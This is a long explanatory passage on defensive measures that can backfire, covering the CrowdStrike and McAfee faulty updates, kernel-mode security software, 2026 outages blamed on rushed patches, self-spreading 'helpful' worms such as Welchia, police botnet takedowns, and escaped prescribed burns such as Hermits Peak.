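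Comparing antivirus software with safeguards that do not need captured malware is a more demanding test. A software update that fixes a flaw stops all malware from exploiting it, including malware that no antivirus company has seen. In the February–March 2026 web test, some attacks failed because the applications they targeted were up to date, and AV-Comparatives noted that updating can "dramatically decrease the risk posed by exploits". An organization can also let computers run only programs from an approved list, which blocks unknown malware by default but requires someone to maintain the list.

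Neither updates nor a list of approved programs would easily replace antivirus software at home. Updates would not have stopped the Montreal participants from installing toolbars, and few households would maintain the list. But updates and scanners miss different attacks, so someone who already has a scanner will usually gain more from prompt updates than from a second scanner, particularly one with the same engine.

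## Security software that crashed the computers it protected

Each added security product is another program that can fail. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers at airlines, banks, hospitals and other organizations. No attacker was involved. The failure was severe because some of CrowdStrike's software runs in the kernel, the part of an operating system with full control of the machine.

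### Why security software runs in the kernel

The kernel connects a computer's programs to its hardware and manages how they use memory. Ordinary programs, such as browsers, run in user mode, where they have limited powers. If a browser crashes, the kernel can close it while everything else keeps working. But if code inside the kernel crashes, the whole machine usually stops.

Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) explains why security companies accept this risk and install drivers that run inside the kernel. Windows notifies the driver when a program starts or a file changes, and the driver can block the action before it happens. The driver can also load early enough in startup to catch malware that starts before ordinary programs do. It is also harder to disable, even for an attacker with administrator privileges.

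CrowdStrike put each new version of its driver through Microsoft's certification tests. But attackers change their methods faster than a company can certify new drivers, so CrowdStrike also sent out small files of detection rules for the driver to read. The certification tests used the rule files that were current at the time. Later files went into the kernel without further certification.

### The CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024

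CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the number of inputs, the pieces of information compared with a detection rule. In February 2024 the company released version 7.11 of its sensor, the program that runs on customers' machines. This version introduced a type of rule for detecting attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to one another. A definitions file specified 21 inputs for rules of this type, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

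The mismatch did no harm as long as no rule used the 21st input. A wildcard in a field matches any value, so the sensor doesn't need to read that input. All 12 of CrowdStrike's automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field. So did the first rules of this type that the company sent to customers, and they worked.

On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which required a particular value in the 21st field. The next time Windows reported an event of this kind, the sensor looked for a 21st entry in a list of 20 memory addresses. It read whatever data came after the list and treated that as an address. The code checked that the address was not zero, but the stray data passed that check. The driver then tried to read from this invalid address, and Windows crashed. A bounds check, which confirms that a requested entry is in the list, would have prevented this, but the sensor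 did not have one.

### Why CrowdStrike's own checks passed the file

CrowdStrike's Content Validator program checked rule files before release. It compared the new rules with the definitions file, which allowed 21 inputs, and approved them. The tool that engineers used to write the rules took its fields from the same file. The rules and the check therefore had the same error, because the file was wrong about the sensors on customers' machines.

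In Rausand's terms, the definitions file was the coupling factor. Even a validator written by a second team would have approved the rule if it had relied on that file.

CrowdStrike could easily have avoided the problem by first loading the new rules onto one ordinary Windows computer with the sensor installed. That computer would probably have crashed within minutes. Such a test checks the rules against the sensor itself instead of a description of it. The company had run a stress test when it introduced the rule type but did not repeat it for each new rule. It now tests every new rule against the sensor.

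### Staged release

CrowdStrike also sent the file to all its customers at once. According to The Hacker News (2024), the update affected machines running version 7.11 or later that were online between 04:09 and 05:27 UTC and received it. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reports that the 8.5 million machines were less than 1 percent of all Windows devices. But essential services relied on many of them, and the trade publication CIO Dive puts the losses of Fortune 500 companies alone at more than $5 billion. By 29 July, about 99 percent of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were back online.

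In a staged release, a company sends an update to a small group of machines, watches for problems, and then sends it to larger groups. If CrowdStrike had started with 1 percent of the machines and stopped when problems appeared, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

Detecting rarer faults requires a larger first group. If an update crashes one machine in 1,000, a first group of 100 machines has about a 90 percent chance of showing no crashes (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). With 3,000 machines, that chance falls to about 5 percent.

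The drawback is delay. In the earlier malware example, waiting an hour allows 1,000 more infections. If a crash and an infection do equal harm, and waiting would keep a bad update off 99 percent of 8.5 million machines, the delay is worthwhile as long as more than about one update in 8,400 is that bad. A company that releases ten updates a day takes a little over two years to release 8,400, so one such failure every two years would justify the hour's wait.

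Waiting would have done even less harm on 19 July. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the purpose of the update as gathering data on possible new attack techniques, so it was not an emergency response to an outbreak.

CrowdStrike now releases rules in stages and lets customers choose when to receive them. It also added the missing bounds check, corrected the number of inputs, and hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code. With the bounds check, a rule with too many inputs may fail to detect an attack, but it should no longer crash the computer.

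### McAfee's faulty update of April 2010

Fourteen years earlier, a false positive had caused a similar failure. On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee released a signature update that wrongly flagged svchost.exe, a core Windows file, as a virus. Microsoft (2010) warned that McAfee's software was quarantining the file, which made computers restart repeatedly.

Bruneau (2010), in *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, reported that the tool companies used to distribute McAfee's updates appeared to spread the bad file faster. The tool could not deliver a correction because the update had cut the affected machines off from the network.

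McAfee said the problem had affected less than half of one percent of its business customers. According to IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe*, some people guessed that as many as 300,000 machines were affected, half of one percent of the 60 million business users McAfee claimed. The head of a computer forensics firm estimated that each repair would take about 30 minutes of manual work, or 150,000 hours for 300,000 machines. McAfee offered to pay reasonable repair costs.

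Virus Bulletin's *McAfee offers payments to cover FP cleanup costs* (2010) reported that the fault apparently affected only one version of Windows XP, and only with a scanning option that was off by default. McAfee's tests should still have caught it, but the company had recently changed its test environment. The blog 404 Tech Support, in a second-hand account of a McAfee presentation, reported that an engineer had altered the environment to match the systems of a government defense customer and that nobody had restored the standard setup.

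Neither company tested the condition that caused its failure. CrowdStrike's driver crashed while evaluating a rule, whereas McAfee's scanner ran normally but wrongly flagged a system file as malware and quarantined it. Moving a scanner out of the kernel would prevent the first kind of failure, but a scanner in user mode could still disable Windows if it had permission to quarantine system files.

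### Security flaws in the scanners themselves

Antivirus software can also give attackers a way into a computer. A scanner automatically opens files from unknown sources, and it usually runs with extensive permissions. If the code that reads those files has a flaw, a malicious file may be able to take control of the scanner and use its permissions.

Serious flaws still turn up in widely used products. In June 2026, *A critical exploit bypasses Microsoft Defender in Windows 11 and Windows 10* (Okemwa, 2026) reported a flaw in Microsoft's own antivirus product that could give attackers full control of a computer. It was a zero-day, a flaw that becomes known before the maker has a fix. *This Microsoft Defender zero-day could give hackers unprecedented access to your system* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that it was the seventh zero-day the same researcher had released in two months.

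Such flaws are a reason to keep the code with the most system privileges small and to have it handle as few untrusted files as possible. They do not mean that people would be safer without antivirus software. In Microsoft's data, unprotected computers had much higher infection rates than protected ones.

### Should security software leave the kernel?

The argument for moving security software out of the kernel is that its crashes would do less damage. Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET told CIO Dive that the CrowdStrike failure would probably have been much less severe if the software had been running in user mode. Windows could have closed the faulty program and kept running, although the computer would have lost some protection until the program restarted.

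The main argument against moving security software out of the kernel is that it would lose its advantage over malware. Jeff Tang, a Windows security consultant, told CIO Dive that in user mode "malware has the same opportunity to stop you" as the security program has to stop the malware. Attackers already use tools designed to shut down security software. Pavel Yosifovich, an expert on how Windows works, added that a kernel driver can stop a new program before it does anything, while a user-mode program learns about it only afterwards. By then, a short-lived malicious program might have finished its work.

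User-mode software may also be slower. Anscombe worried that customers would respond by turning protections off, leaving themselves less safe even if the software never crashed.

These objections are strongest if Windows gives a user-mode security program no special help, but Windows can protect selected user-mode programs from tampering. In its 2024 guidance, Microsoft also suggested a compromise in which a small kernel driver collects data and blocks attacks, while a user-mode program does the complicated work, such as reading rule files. CrowdStrike's driver was processing a rule when it crashed, and this design would move that kind of work out of the kernel.

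Windows could go further and do the monitoring and blocking in the kernel, on instructions from a security program in user mode. The security program would then need fewer powers but would depend more on Microsoft. A flaw in a Windows interface shared by several vendors' products could weaken all of them. This risk partly exists already, because the products' kernel drivers rely on Windows for notifications. Still, companies that run two security products for diversity would get less of it than they might expect.

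### Microsoft's project in 2026

Microsoft has taken this second approach. In November 2024 it launched the Windows Resiliency Initiative, a program to prevent large outages and speed up recovery from them. Under the initiative, companies in Microsoft's antivirus partner program must now release security updates gradually and monitor the results, according to Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025). Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025) reports that since April 2025 these companies have had to meet the partner program's requirements to keep the right to have their antivirus drivers signed for Windows.

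The initiative also added quick machine recovery, which lets Microsoft send a repair to computers that can no longer start normally. McAfee's customers had no such option in 2010. The feature could greatly reduce the manual work after a bad update, though it does not prevent one.

The Windows endpoint security platform moves security software out of the kernel. Microsoft gave security companies a private preview in mid-2025 and made the platform generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. According to Microsoft's *What's next*, security products can use it from user mode to monitor and block activity involving files, running programs, the Windows settings database and other system objects. Windows has recovery mechanisms in case a protection rule causes trouble during startup.

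Eight companies have announced products that will use the platform:

| Company | Planned availability |
|---|---|
| Bitdefender, Sophos | Last quarter of 2026 |
| CrowdStrike | First quarter of 2027 |
| ESET | February 2027 |
| Microsoft (Defender) | First quarter of 2027, as a preview |
| SentinelOne, Trellix, TrendAI | First half of 2027 |

Few of these products will leave the kernel entirely, at least at first. Cimpanu (2026), in *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel*, describes the change as a partial transition, and CrowdStrike says it will use the platform to "augment" its kernel-level protection. Microsoft will continue to support other companies' kernel drivers. This is close to the mixture of kernel and user-mode software that Anscombe predicted. The change should reduce the amount of code that can crash Windows, but a product that keeps even a small kernel driver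 can still crash it. It is too early to know how well the new versions will resist attackers.

### The outages of November 2026

Hurried fixes for security flaws can also cause outages. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, technical failures disrupted Microsoft 365, US air travel, payments at JPMorgan Chase, Apple's online services and a classified network at the US National Security Agency. The failure at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that the government and the companies said there was no evidence that the disruptions were connected or caused by a cyberattack.

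The NSA said that its network had gone down during "scheduled routine maintenance". In October, after AI helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, the authorities had urged organizations to install fixes quickly. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did not come back up properly after the patching, and that this had happened at the NSA. The two accounts are compatible, since installing patches is a form of maintenance.

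The evidence about the other outages is weaker. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a report, based on three unnamed sources, that Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that rushed fixes for AI-found flaws were to blame. JPMorgan publicly blamed a software bug. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage, which it traced partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, before the PHP alert.

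Stanciuc reports that Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed about 1,400 flaws, up from about 170 a year before. If each fix independently had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing an outage at a particular organization, that increase would raise the organization's chance of at least one outage that month from about 1.7 percent to about 13 percent. Microsoft bundles its fixes, so the real risk does not follow this formula exactly, but it probably rises further if staff have less time to test each one.

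AI is helping defenders find flaws early enough to fix them before an attack, but finding flaws faster does not make the fixes safer. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, said that AI was better at exploiting bugs than at fixing them. Former security officials quoted in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) warned that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime.

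Staged release is harder to justify for these fixes than it was for CrowdStrike's data-gathering rules. Google reported in November that attackers were using AI to work out which flaws patches fixed. Once a patch is public, every machine still waiting for it is in more danger. An organization can keep the wait short by first installing the patch on a few machines of each type and restarting them, which should reveal many of the systems that will fail to restart.

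## Worms released to remove other worms

Computer owners have to decide how soon to install a patch, since waiting leaves their machines open to attack and rushing can break them. In August 2003, somebody released a worm that installed a patch without the owners' permission. A worm is a self-contained program that spreads over a network by itself, whereas a virus in the narrow sense attaches itself to another program or a disk.

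### Creeper and Reaper

The first known worm written to remove another dates from the early 1970s. Bob Thomas, a programmer at Bolt Beranek and Newman, was developing a way for programs to move between computers on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. His demonstration program, Creeper, moved from machine to machine and printed "I'm the Creeper, catch me if you can." His colleague Ray Tomlinson wrote a version that could also copy itself. A bug might have made it go on copying forever, so Tomlinson wrote Reaper to find copies of Creeper and shut them down.

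In OSNews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper* (2014), Tomlinson said that at most 28 machines could have run Creeper, so Reaper could keep track of which ones it had visited. The machines' operators had agreed to take part, and Creeper never caused them trouble. Reaper's success is therefore weak evidence of how such a program would do against hostile software on strangers' computers. When the interviewer asked whether a modern Reaper could work, Tomlinson thought about it for "about 45 seconds" and said it would not be practical.

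The historical record is thin. Tomlinson was speaking some forty years later, had kept no code, and gave two different motives for writing Reaper: the risk of runaway copies and "the satisfaction of having done it." An earlier account, *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982), gives Creeper and Reaper a paragraph each in a history it calls probably incomplete. Kopriva (2021), in *50 years of malware?*, found good evidence that Creeper dates from 1971 but none for the exact day, and could not date Reaper.

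Popular versions of the story are more dramatic. In one, from a 1984 *Scientific American* column reprinted in Coding Horror's *Core War*, Creeper crowds out useful programs at an unnamed company until Reaper destroys every copy. The columnist, A. K. Dewdney, had heard the story secondhand and wrongly guessed that it combined two other programs. Creeper was not malicious, though later writers often call Reaper the first antivirus program.

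### The Xerox worm

Shoch and Hupp also had difficulties with a worm at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, California. Their worms used idle computers at night. Each copy searched for a free machine and sent it a request to load the program, which could load only if the machine accepted. The worms contained no code for writing to a disk, so they could not damage anyone's files.

One night the researchers left a small worm running, and in the morning they found that dozens of machines had crashed. They suspected that one copy had become corrupted as it moved. Every machine that loaded the bad copy crashed, so the worm kept searching for replacements and crashed those too. Some of the computers were in locked rooms, but the researchers had built in an emergency signal to stop every copy. The signal stopped the worm after about 100 machines had crashed.

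The worm's programmers later wrote a separate program to monitor the network and shut down any worm that grew too large. After that the worms ran without trouble, one of them for more than a month. But they ran in only one building, on one type of computer, and the programmers were there to stop them.

### Welchia, August 2003

The Blaster worm began spreading among Windows computers on 11 August 2003, through a flaw that Microsoft had already patched. A week later, a second worm, which antivirus companies called Welchia or Nachi, appeared and spread through the same flaw. It removed Blaster and tried to download and install Microsoft's patch. Bekker (2003) called it an apparently misguided attempt to do good in *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster*.

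Welchia reached the US Navy's main internal network on the afternoon of Monday 18 August. According to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003), it infected thousands of computers and brought web services for 50,000 PCs nearly to a standstill. It also clogged email and shared drives. Nicholas Weaver (2003), a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a security mailing list of a report that three-quarters of the network was unusable. The Navy denied taking the network offline. Only the unclassified part was affected.

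The Navy had not needed Welchia to stop Blaster, because its antivirus software already had a signature for Blaster and had kept it out. The Navy was testing Microsoft's patch because earlier patches had caused problems, and it had planned to start installing it that week. A Navy official said of the decision to be cautious, "Usually, it rewards you; sometimes it penalizes you." Symantec, the Navy's antivirus supplier, had no signature for Welchia until Monday night.

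On Tuesday the worm hit Air Canada, which was still recovering from a power blackout the week before. Associated Press' *Computer virus hinders Air Canada operations* reported that staff had to check in passengers by hand at airports across the country. The worm also disrupted the airline's call center. The Irish Times' *Virus cripples Air Canada check-in counters* reported that the worm did not affect flight operations systems.

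Five weeks later, Welchia got into the US State Department's unclassified network in Washington. For nine hours on 23 September, consular staff abroad could not check visa applicants against a database of suspected terrorists and criminals, so they issued no visas. Early reports said Welchia had infected the database system. IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus* reports that a spokeswoman denied this and said the department had cut the system off as a precaution.

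Welchia's total spread is uncertain. Enterprise Systems Journal's *State Department Blames Welchia Virus for Shutdown* (2003) puts it at hundreds of thousands of computers without explaining the figure. Internet News' *Blaster 'Fixer' Worm Sprouts New Versions* gives a more precise count of 572,000, but for Blaster. Neither source reports how many computers Welchia patched, so its benefits are even harder to estimate than its spread. It probably protected some computers whose owners would never have installed the patch.

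### Why a helpful worm clogs a network

A worm without a list of vulnerable computers has to search for them. If a network has a million possible addresses and 1,000 of them belong to unpatched computers, an administrator with a list needs to contact only those 1,000. A worm that tries addresses at random needs about 1,000 attempts on average to find the first unpatched computer, and about a million to find the last once only one is left. Finding all of them takes about 7.5 million attempts on average.

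The worm also cannot detect when every computer has the patch, so its copies keep searching. If each of the 1,000 copies tries ten addresses a second, they make 864 million attempts a day. Reaper avoided this problem because it had only 28 machines to visit. A worm's author can set a date for the copies to delete themselves, but has to choose it without knowing how fast the worm will spread. One modified version of Welchia would not try to remove itself until 2004.

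### Cohen's case and Bontchev's objections

Computer scientists had argued about helpful viruses for years before Welchia. Fred Cohen, who proved that no virus detector can be perfect, made the case for them in a 1991 paper, *A Case for Benevolent Viruses*. His main example was a maintenance virus that would do routine work for system administrators, such as deleting old files and checking for errors, according to the University of Southern California's Viterbi engineering school. IT World Canada's *Viruses* describes a broader version, in which programs would move around a network and recruit computers as needed.

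Cohen's maintenance virus ran only on machines where the administrator had placed a particular file as an invitation. Copies that did too little useful work shut themselves down, which was supposed to limit their number.

The most thorough reply came in 1994 from Bontchev, in *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?* Bontchev, a virus researcher at the University of Hamburg, had asked members of an online forum why they disliked the idea, and sorted their answers into twelve objections. The most important for Welchia were:

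- **Control:** the author can't decide where a virus goes, or easily recall it if it has a bug.
- **Consent:** changing other people's data without permission is unethical, and in many countries illegal.
- **Compatibility:** a virus will reach computers on which nobody has tested it.
- **Waste:** its copies use up computing resources.
- **Effectiveness:** an ordinary program could do the same job without the risks of copying itself.
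- **Misuse:** an attacker could add harmful code to a good virus and use it to get into other people's computers.
- **Responsibility:** calling some viruses beneficial gives irresponsible virus writers an excuse.

Asking permission before each infection would not necessarily solve the consent problem. Bontchev imagined a hospital computer that must act urgently to keep a patient alive but stops to ask whether a virus may infect a program. If nobody is there to answer, the patient could die.

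Bontchev thought Cohen's invitation file dealt with several of the objections. But the virus checked only the file's name, and an attacker could remove the check from a copy of the virus. The virus was also of little use, because most computers could already delete temporary files on a schedule.

Bontchev's paper also proposes an acceptable kind of self-copying program, which enters a computer only after the owner has sent a digitally signed request and can prove its own identity. The paper's best existing example was a company server that checked each computer at login and offered it the latest antivirus software. Users could refuse, but then they lost access to the network. Such a system copies part of itself to other computers, so it counts as a virus under Cohen's broad definition, though hardly anyone would call it one. Much of the disagreement between the two sides was about this definition.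 WeLiveSecurity's *The Good Virus* (2011) noted that Bontchev's example was close to how antivirus updates had come to work.

### Which objections Welchia bore out

The outages at the Navy and Air Canada confirmed the objections about waste and control. Welchia's author could not keep it off networks already safe from Blaster. Nobody could recall it after its release, whereas Shoch and Hupp had been able to stop their worm with one signal.

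The Navy case also shows why consent matters. The Navy's administrators had a good reason to wait, and they knew things about their network that the worm's author did not. *Benevolent Worms* (Schneier, 2008) makes the more general point that it is good to patch people's machines without annoying them, but not without their consent. Unpatched computers endanger other people, which is a reasonable argument for making owners install patches or for disconnecting their machines, but it doesn't justify letting an anonymous programmer decide what to do with them.

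The evidence on compatibility is weaker. Symantec warned that Welchia made computers unstable, but the reported outages came mainly from network traffic or from precautions against the worm, and none of the reports blamed the patch. Modified versions appeared within days, which gives the misuse objection some support, but the one described above seems to have had the same purpose as the original. Bontchev's point about excuses is hard to test because Welchia's author did not come forward.

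Welchia left open whether releasing a worm to remove another is effective. Microsoft's patch was available without any worm, but many people had not installed it. Schneier agreed that patching was "in shambles," especially at home. The best argument for such a worm is that it can reach neglected computers that an update system can't.

Welchia was not a fair test of Cohen's proposal, because it entered computers without the invitation Cohen required. But requiring an invitation would have removed most of Welchia's advantage, since people who don't install patches are unlikely to invite a worm to install them.

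### Removing malware through its own control channel

Police have since found a way to clean neglected computers without releasing a worm. Much modern malware regularly contacts a control server for instructions or updates, which lets criminals run thousands of infected computers as a network, or botnet. If the authorities take over the server, they can use it to disable the malware.

Emotet was malware that spread mainly through spam email and installed other malware, including ransomware. According to the Justice Department's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, in January 2021 police outside the United States, working with the FBI, replaced the malware on Emotet's servers with a file of their own. Infected computers downloaded the file as part of a scheduled Emotet update, and it stopped the criminals who ran Emotet from communicating with them. The file did not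 remove any other malware that Emotet had installed.

Investigators had identified about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected between April 2020 and mid-January 2021, including more than 45,000 in the United States. The police file was also set to uninstall Emotet on 25 April 2021. SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* puts the number of computers affected at roughly one million and credits the Dutch police, while TechTarget's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* credits the Germans. Neither total counts confirmed removals, and both could be correct because the larger one covers more than nine months, during which some owners could have removed Emotet.

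The removal of PlugX, which ended in January 2025, had a clearer legal basis in the United States. Hackers working for the Chinese government had used a version of this malware to steal information. The French security company Sekoia found the hackers' control server in September 2023, and French police had taken it over by July 2024, as Courthouse News reported. The server could send PlugX a command to delete its files and then itself.

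The FBI first tested the command to make sure it worked and did not interfere with a computer's normal functions. It then obtained the first of nine warrants in August 2024. By the time the last one expired on 3 January 2025, the operation had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States, according to the Justice Department. The FBI arranged for internet providers to notify the owners.

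Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese PlugX Malware Deleted in Global Law Enforcement Operation* reports that a wider campaign in ten countries sent 59,475 removal commands to 5,539 internet addresses. Several computers can share an address, and one computer may receive a command more than once, so neither figure gives the number of computers cleaned.

In another court-authorized operation, the Justice Department used the Moobot malware to delete stolen and malicious files from routers that Russian military intelligence had taken over. The department also changed the routers' firewall rules to keep the hackers out, and owners could reverse those changes.

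### What the authorities did differently

The biggest difference from Welchia is that the authorities did not have to probe millions of addresses for targets, because infected computers identified themselves by contacting a server that the police controlled. The removal commands also did not copy themselves. If the PlugX command had damaged one percent of the American machines, about 43 would have needed repair, and the FBI could have stopped sending it as soon as it learned of the problem.

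The actions were also narrower. Welchia installed a patch that could affect how Windows worked, while the PlugX command deleted only the malware and files it had created. That made the command much easier to test, but deleting malware does not close the security hole that let it in. The Justice Department urged owners to use antivirus software and install updates to avoid another infection.

The owners did not consent to these operations either, and most did not know that their computers were infected. For PlugX in the United States, a court gave permission instead, and the owners knew afterwards which agency to blame if their computers broke. This only partly answers Schneier's objection. Responsibility was less clear in the Emotet operation, because foreign police supplied the file that American computers downloaded.

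Removing malware accountably takes time. More than a year passed between the discovery of the PlugX server and the end of the American operation, whereas Welchia appeared a week after Blaster. Police also need a control server to take over, and Blaster spread without one. Protection against a worm like that depends on patches and other defenses already in place, such as the signature that kept Blaster out of the Navy's network.

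## Prescribed fire used to limit wildfires

Land managers light prescribed fires in weather they choose, to burn off fuel that could feed a wildfire. Like the Welchia worm, these fires can escape control. But the US Forest Service lights thousands of them a year and counts its escapes, so their failure rate is much easier to estimate than that of helpful worms.

### How burning removes fuel

Fires in dry forests spread mostly through surface fuel, such as dead needles, grass and fallen branches. Shrubs and small trees act as ladder fuel, which lets flames climb into the crowns of large trees. Crown fires kill more trees and are harder to stop. In the pine and mixed-conifer forests of the western United States, frequent low-intensity fires once limited both kinds of fuel. Davis, Peeler and colleagues (2024), in *Tamm review*, attribute today's heavy fuel loads to the suppression of wildfires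 over the last century and the exclusion of Indigenous burning.

A prescribed fire imitates low-intensity fires. It burns the litter and undergrowth but leaves most large trees alive, so a later wildfire has less to burn near the ground and fewer routes into the crowns. Where too much fuel has built up for a safe burn, crews have to thin the trees first.

The fuel for a prescribed fire has to be dry enough to burn but damp enough to keep the flames low. In March 2022, managers in New Mexico put off a burn at Las Dispensas because the wind was too strong and the dead wood too wet. They lit it in April and lost control of it within hours.

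### What a burn plan fixes in advance

The U.S. Forest Service's *Gallinas-Las Dispensas Prescribed Fire Declared Wildfire Review* (2022) describes the plan for burning Las Dispensas, an area of about 1,200 acres in the Santa Fe National Forest. The plan's prescription, or set of permitted conditions, allowed a relative humidity of 12 to 60 percent and a wind of up to 8 miles an hour at flame height. It also set limits for temperature and fuel moisture. If the humidity fell close to 12 percent, the crew had to measure the weather every half hour instead of every hour.

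Before a prescribed fire, managers divide the area into smaller units and clear firelines, which are strips without fuel, to hold the fire in. On the day of the burn, the burn boss, who is in charge on site, completes a checklist and lights a small test fire. Some of the crew then light the main fire while others watch for spot fires, which start where embers land across the line. Contingency crews elsewhere stay ready to help.

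The U.S. Forest Service requires the crew to stop lighting if conditions move outside the prescription. Stopping does not put out what is already burning, so the plan also covers when to declare a wildfire and bring in more firefighters. According to the agency's *National Prescribed Fire Program Review* (2022), officials have often made this declaration too late.

### Evidence from later wildfires

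Davis and colleagues combined 40 studies of wildfires that had burned both treated and untreated land in the western United States. The studies measured severity in different ways, such as the share of trees killed or the height of scorching. To compare them, the researchers divided the severity on treated land by the severity on untreated land and averaged the logarithms of these ratios. They then converted the averages back into percentages:

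| Earlier treatment | Average reduction in wildfire severity |
|---|---|
| Thinning, then prescribed fire | 72% |
| Thinning, then burning the debris in piles | 62% |
| Prescribed fire alone | 62% |
| Thinning alone | 27% |
| An earlier wildfire | 25% |

If a wildfire killed half the trees on untreated land, a 62 percent reduction would mean it killed about 19 percent on treated land. Neither thinning alone nor earlier wildfires had a statistically significant effect. Thinning alone leaves debris on the ground, and in 40 percent of the observations it made the wildfire more severe.

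The benefit fades over time. Averaged over all the treatments, severity was 66 percent lower when the wildfire came within ten years of treatment and 28 percent lower when it came later. The real decline in benefit may be steeper, because the older group included some studies that mixed old and recent treatments. The studies with exact dates showed no decline during the first decade.

These were not randomized experiments. Davis and colleagues note that managers may have burned some sites without thinning because those sites had less fuel to begin with, which would make burning alone look more effective than it is.

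Kelp, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Recent Prescribed Burning and Land Management on Wildfire Burn Severity*, found a much smaller effect in the extreme fire season of 2020. Severity was only 16 percent lower on land deliberately burned in the previous two years than in a ring of untreated land around it. The effect was even weaker near homes. Davis and colleagues found no clear sign that treatments work less well in severe fire weather, so the season's extreme weather may not explain the smaller effect. The method may have hidden part of the effect. The records gave a point and an acreage for each burn but no boundary, so some land in the "treated" circles had probably not burned.

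The untreated rings may also have benefited from the burns beside them. Stanford's *Prescribed burns could cut California wildfire smoke by 10%* (2026) describes a study by Iván Higuera-Mendieta and Marshall Burke, who found that low-severity fire reduced later fire risk up to five kilometers away. On the burned land, the risk of a very severe fire initially fell by 92 percent, but in shrublands the benefit faded within four years. California has had too little prescribed fire to study at this scale, so the researchers used mild wildfires instead. Kelp and colleagues caution that such fires often start from lightning and differ from prescribed fires in season and location.

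Prescribed fires also make smoke. In Higuera-Mendieta and Burke's simulations, burning 500,000 acres of California conifer forest a year raised smoke pollution by about 50 percent in the early years but lowered the total over a decade by about 10 percent.

A prescribed burn can limit a wildfire on the treated land only if the wildfire arrives before the fuel grows back. If the fuel grows back in ten years and an acre has a 2 percent chance of a wildfire each year, the chance of at least one wildfire in that time is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. More than four out of five treated acres would then need another burn before any wildfire reached them.

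### How often burns escape

The U.S. Forest Service reported in 2022 that it lights about 4,500 prescribed fires a year, on about 1.3 million acres, and that 99.84 percent go according to plan. That leaves about seven escapes a year. If escapes were independent, fewer than one year in a thousand would pass without one. To average one escape a year, the agency would need 99.98 percent of its burns to go as planned.

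In a later, lower count reported by The Independent, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found 43 documented escapes among 50,000 burns from 2012 to 2021, a rate of 0.086 percent. At that rate, a year of 4,500 burns would have about four escapes. Wyoming Public Media (2024), covering the same GAO report, gave seven escapes a year. The two figures may cover different years or define an escape differently, but both put the rate well under 1 percent.

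The Forest Service expects to need prescribed fire on 2.5 to 4 million acres a year to meet its goals. If its escape rate and average burn size stayed the same, about 14 to 22 burns would escape each year. The escape rate counts every escape equally, regardless of how much it destroys.

### Las Dispensas, 6 April 2022

The Las Dispensas burn was part of a project to protect the water supply of Las Vegas, New Mexico, where ash and sediment had washed into the treatment works after a wildfire in 2000. On the morning of the burn, the forecast minimum humidity was 9 to 13 percent, so the air might become drier than the burn plan allowed.

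The Hermits Peak wildfire began as a prescribed burn. The crew lit the test fire at 11:34 a.m. on a ridge with little fuel, and the burn boss judged it successful an hour later. At about 2:26 p.m., burning treetops started a larger spot fire, which the crew contained at a quarter of an acre. They paused, then resumed lighting at about 3:45. Ten minutes later there were several new spot fires, and the crew stopped again. The humidity reading at 4:00 was 10 percent. By 4:30 the fire was running uphill through the treetops, and minutes later the responsible official declared it a wildfire.

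The U.S. Forest Service found that the forest was much drier than the crew realized. Snow the weekend before had given a false impression of dampness after a long drought. The lookout's electronic weather meter also seems to have overstated the humidity at times. At 1:00 p.m. it showed 22 percent, but the temperatures recorded with that reading implied 11 percent, already below the limit.

One of the precautions made the fire worse. To strengthen the firelines, workers had cut trees and branches and dragged the debris at least 66 feet into the area to be burned. When the fire reached these heavy concentrations of debris, the flames climbed into the trees and threw embers across the line.

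The planners' fuel estimates also left out the grass that grew after an earlier thinning let in more light. They used the same estimates to predict the fire's behavior and to decide how many people they needed, so one error weakened several safeguards. They estimated that crews would need to clear about 1,500 feet of line an hour to contain an escape, but a fuller calculation that allowed for both sides of the fire gave at least 3,200 feet. The contingency crews were at a training event in Taos, nearly two hours away, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Findings in fire report 'incredibly disturbing'* (2022).

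The reviewers concluded that the crew had followed its approved plan. This is hard to reconcile with their other findings. The humidity was below the limit for at least an hour, the crew did not switch to half-hourly measurements, and the test fire was not in a representative place, although the plan required it to be. The crew believed conditions were within the limits. They were under pressure to catch up after a government shutdown, the pandemic and a court order protecting spotted owls had delayed their work.

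### The second escape at Calf Canyon

The same ranger district had burned piles of wood in January 2022 under varying amounts of snow. El Defensor Chieftain reported that crews thought the fire was out and stopped monitoring it. The fire smoldered underground through several snowstorms and resurfaced in April as the Calf Canyon fire, which merged with Hermits Peak later that month.

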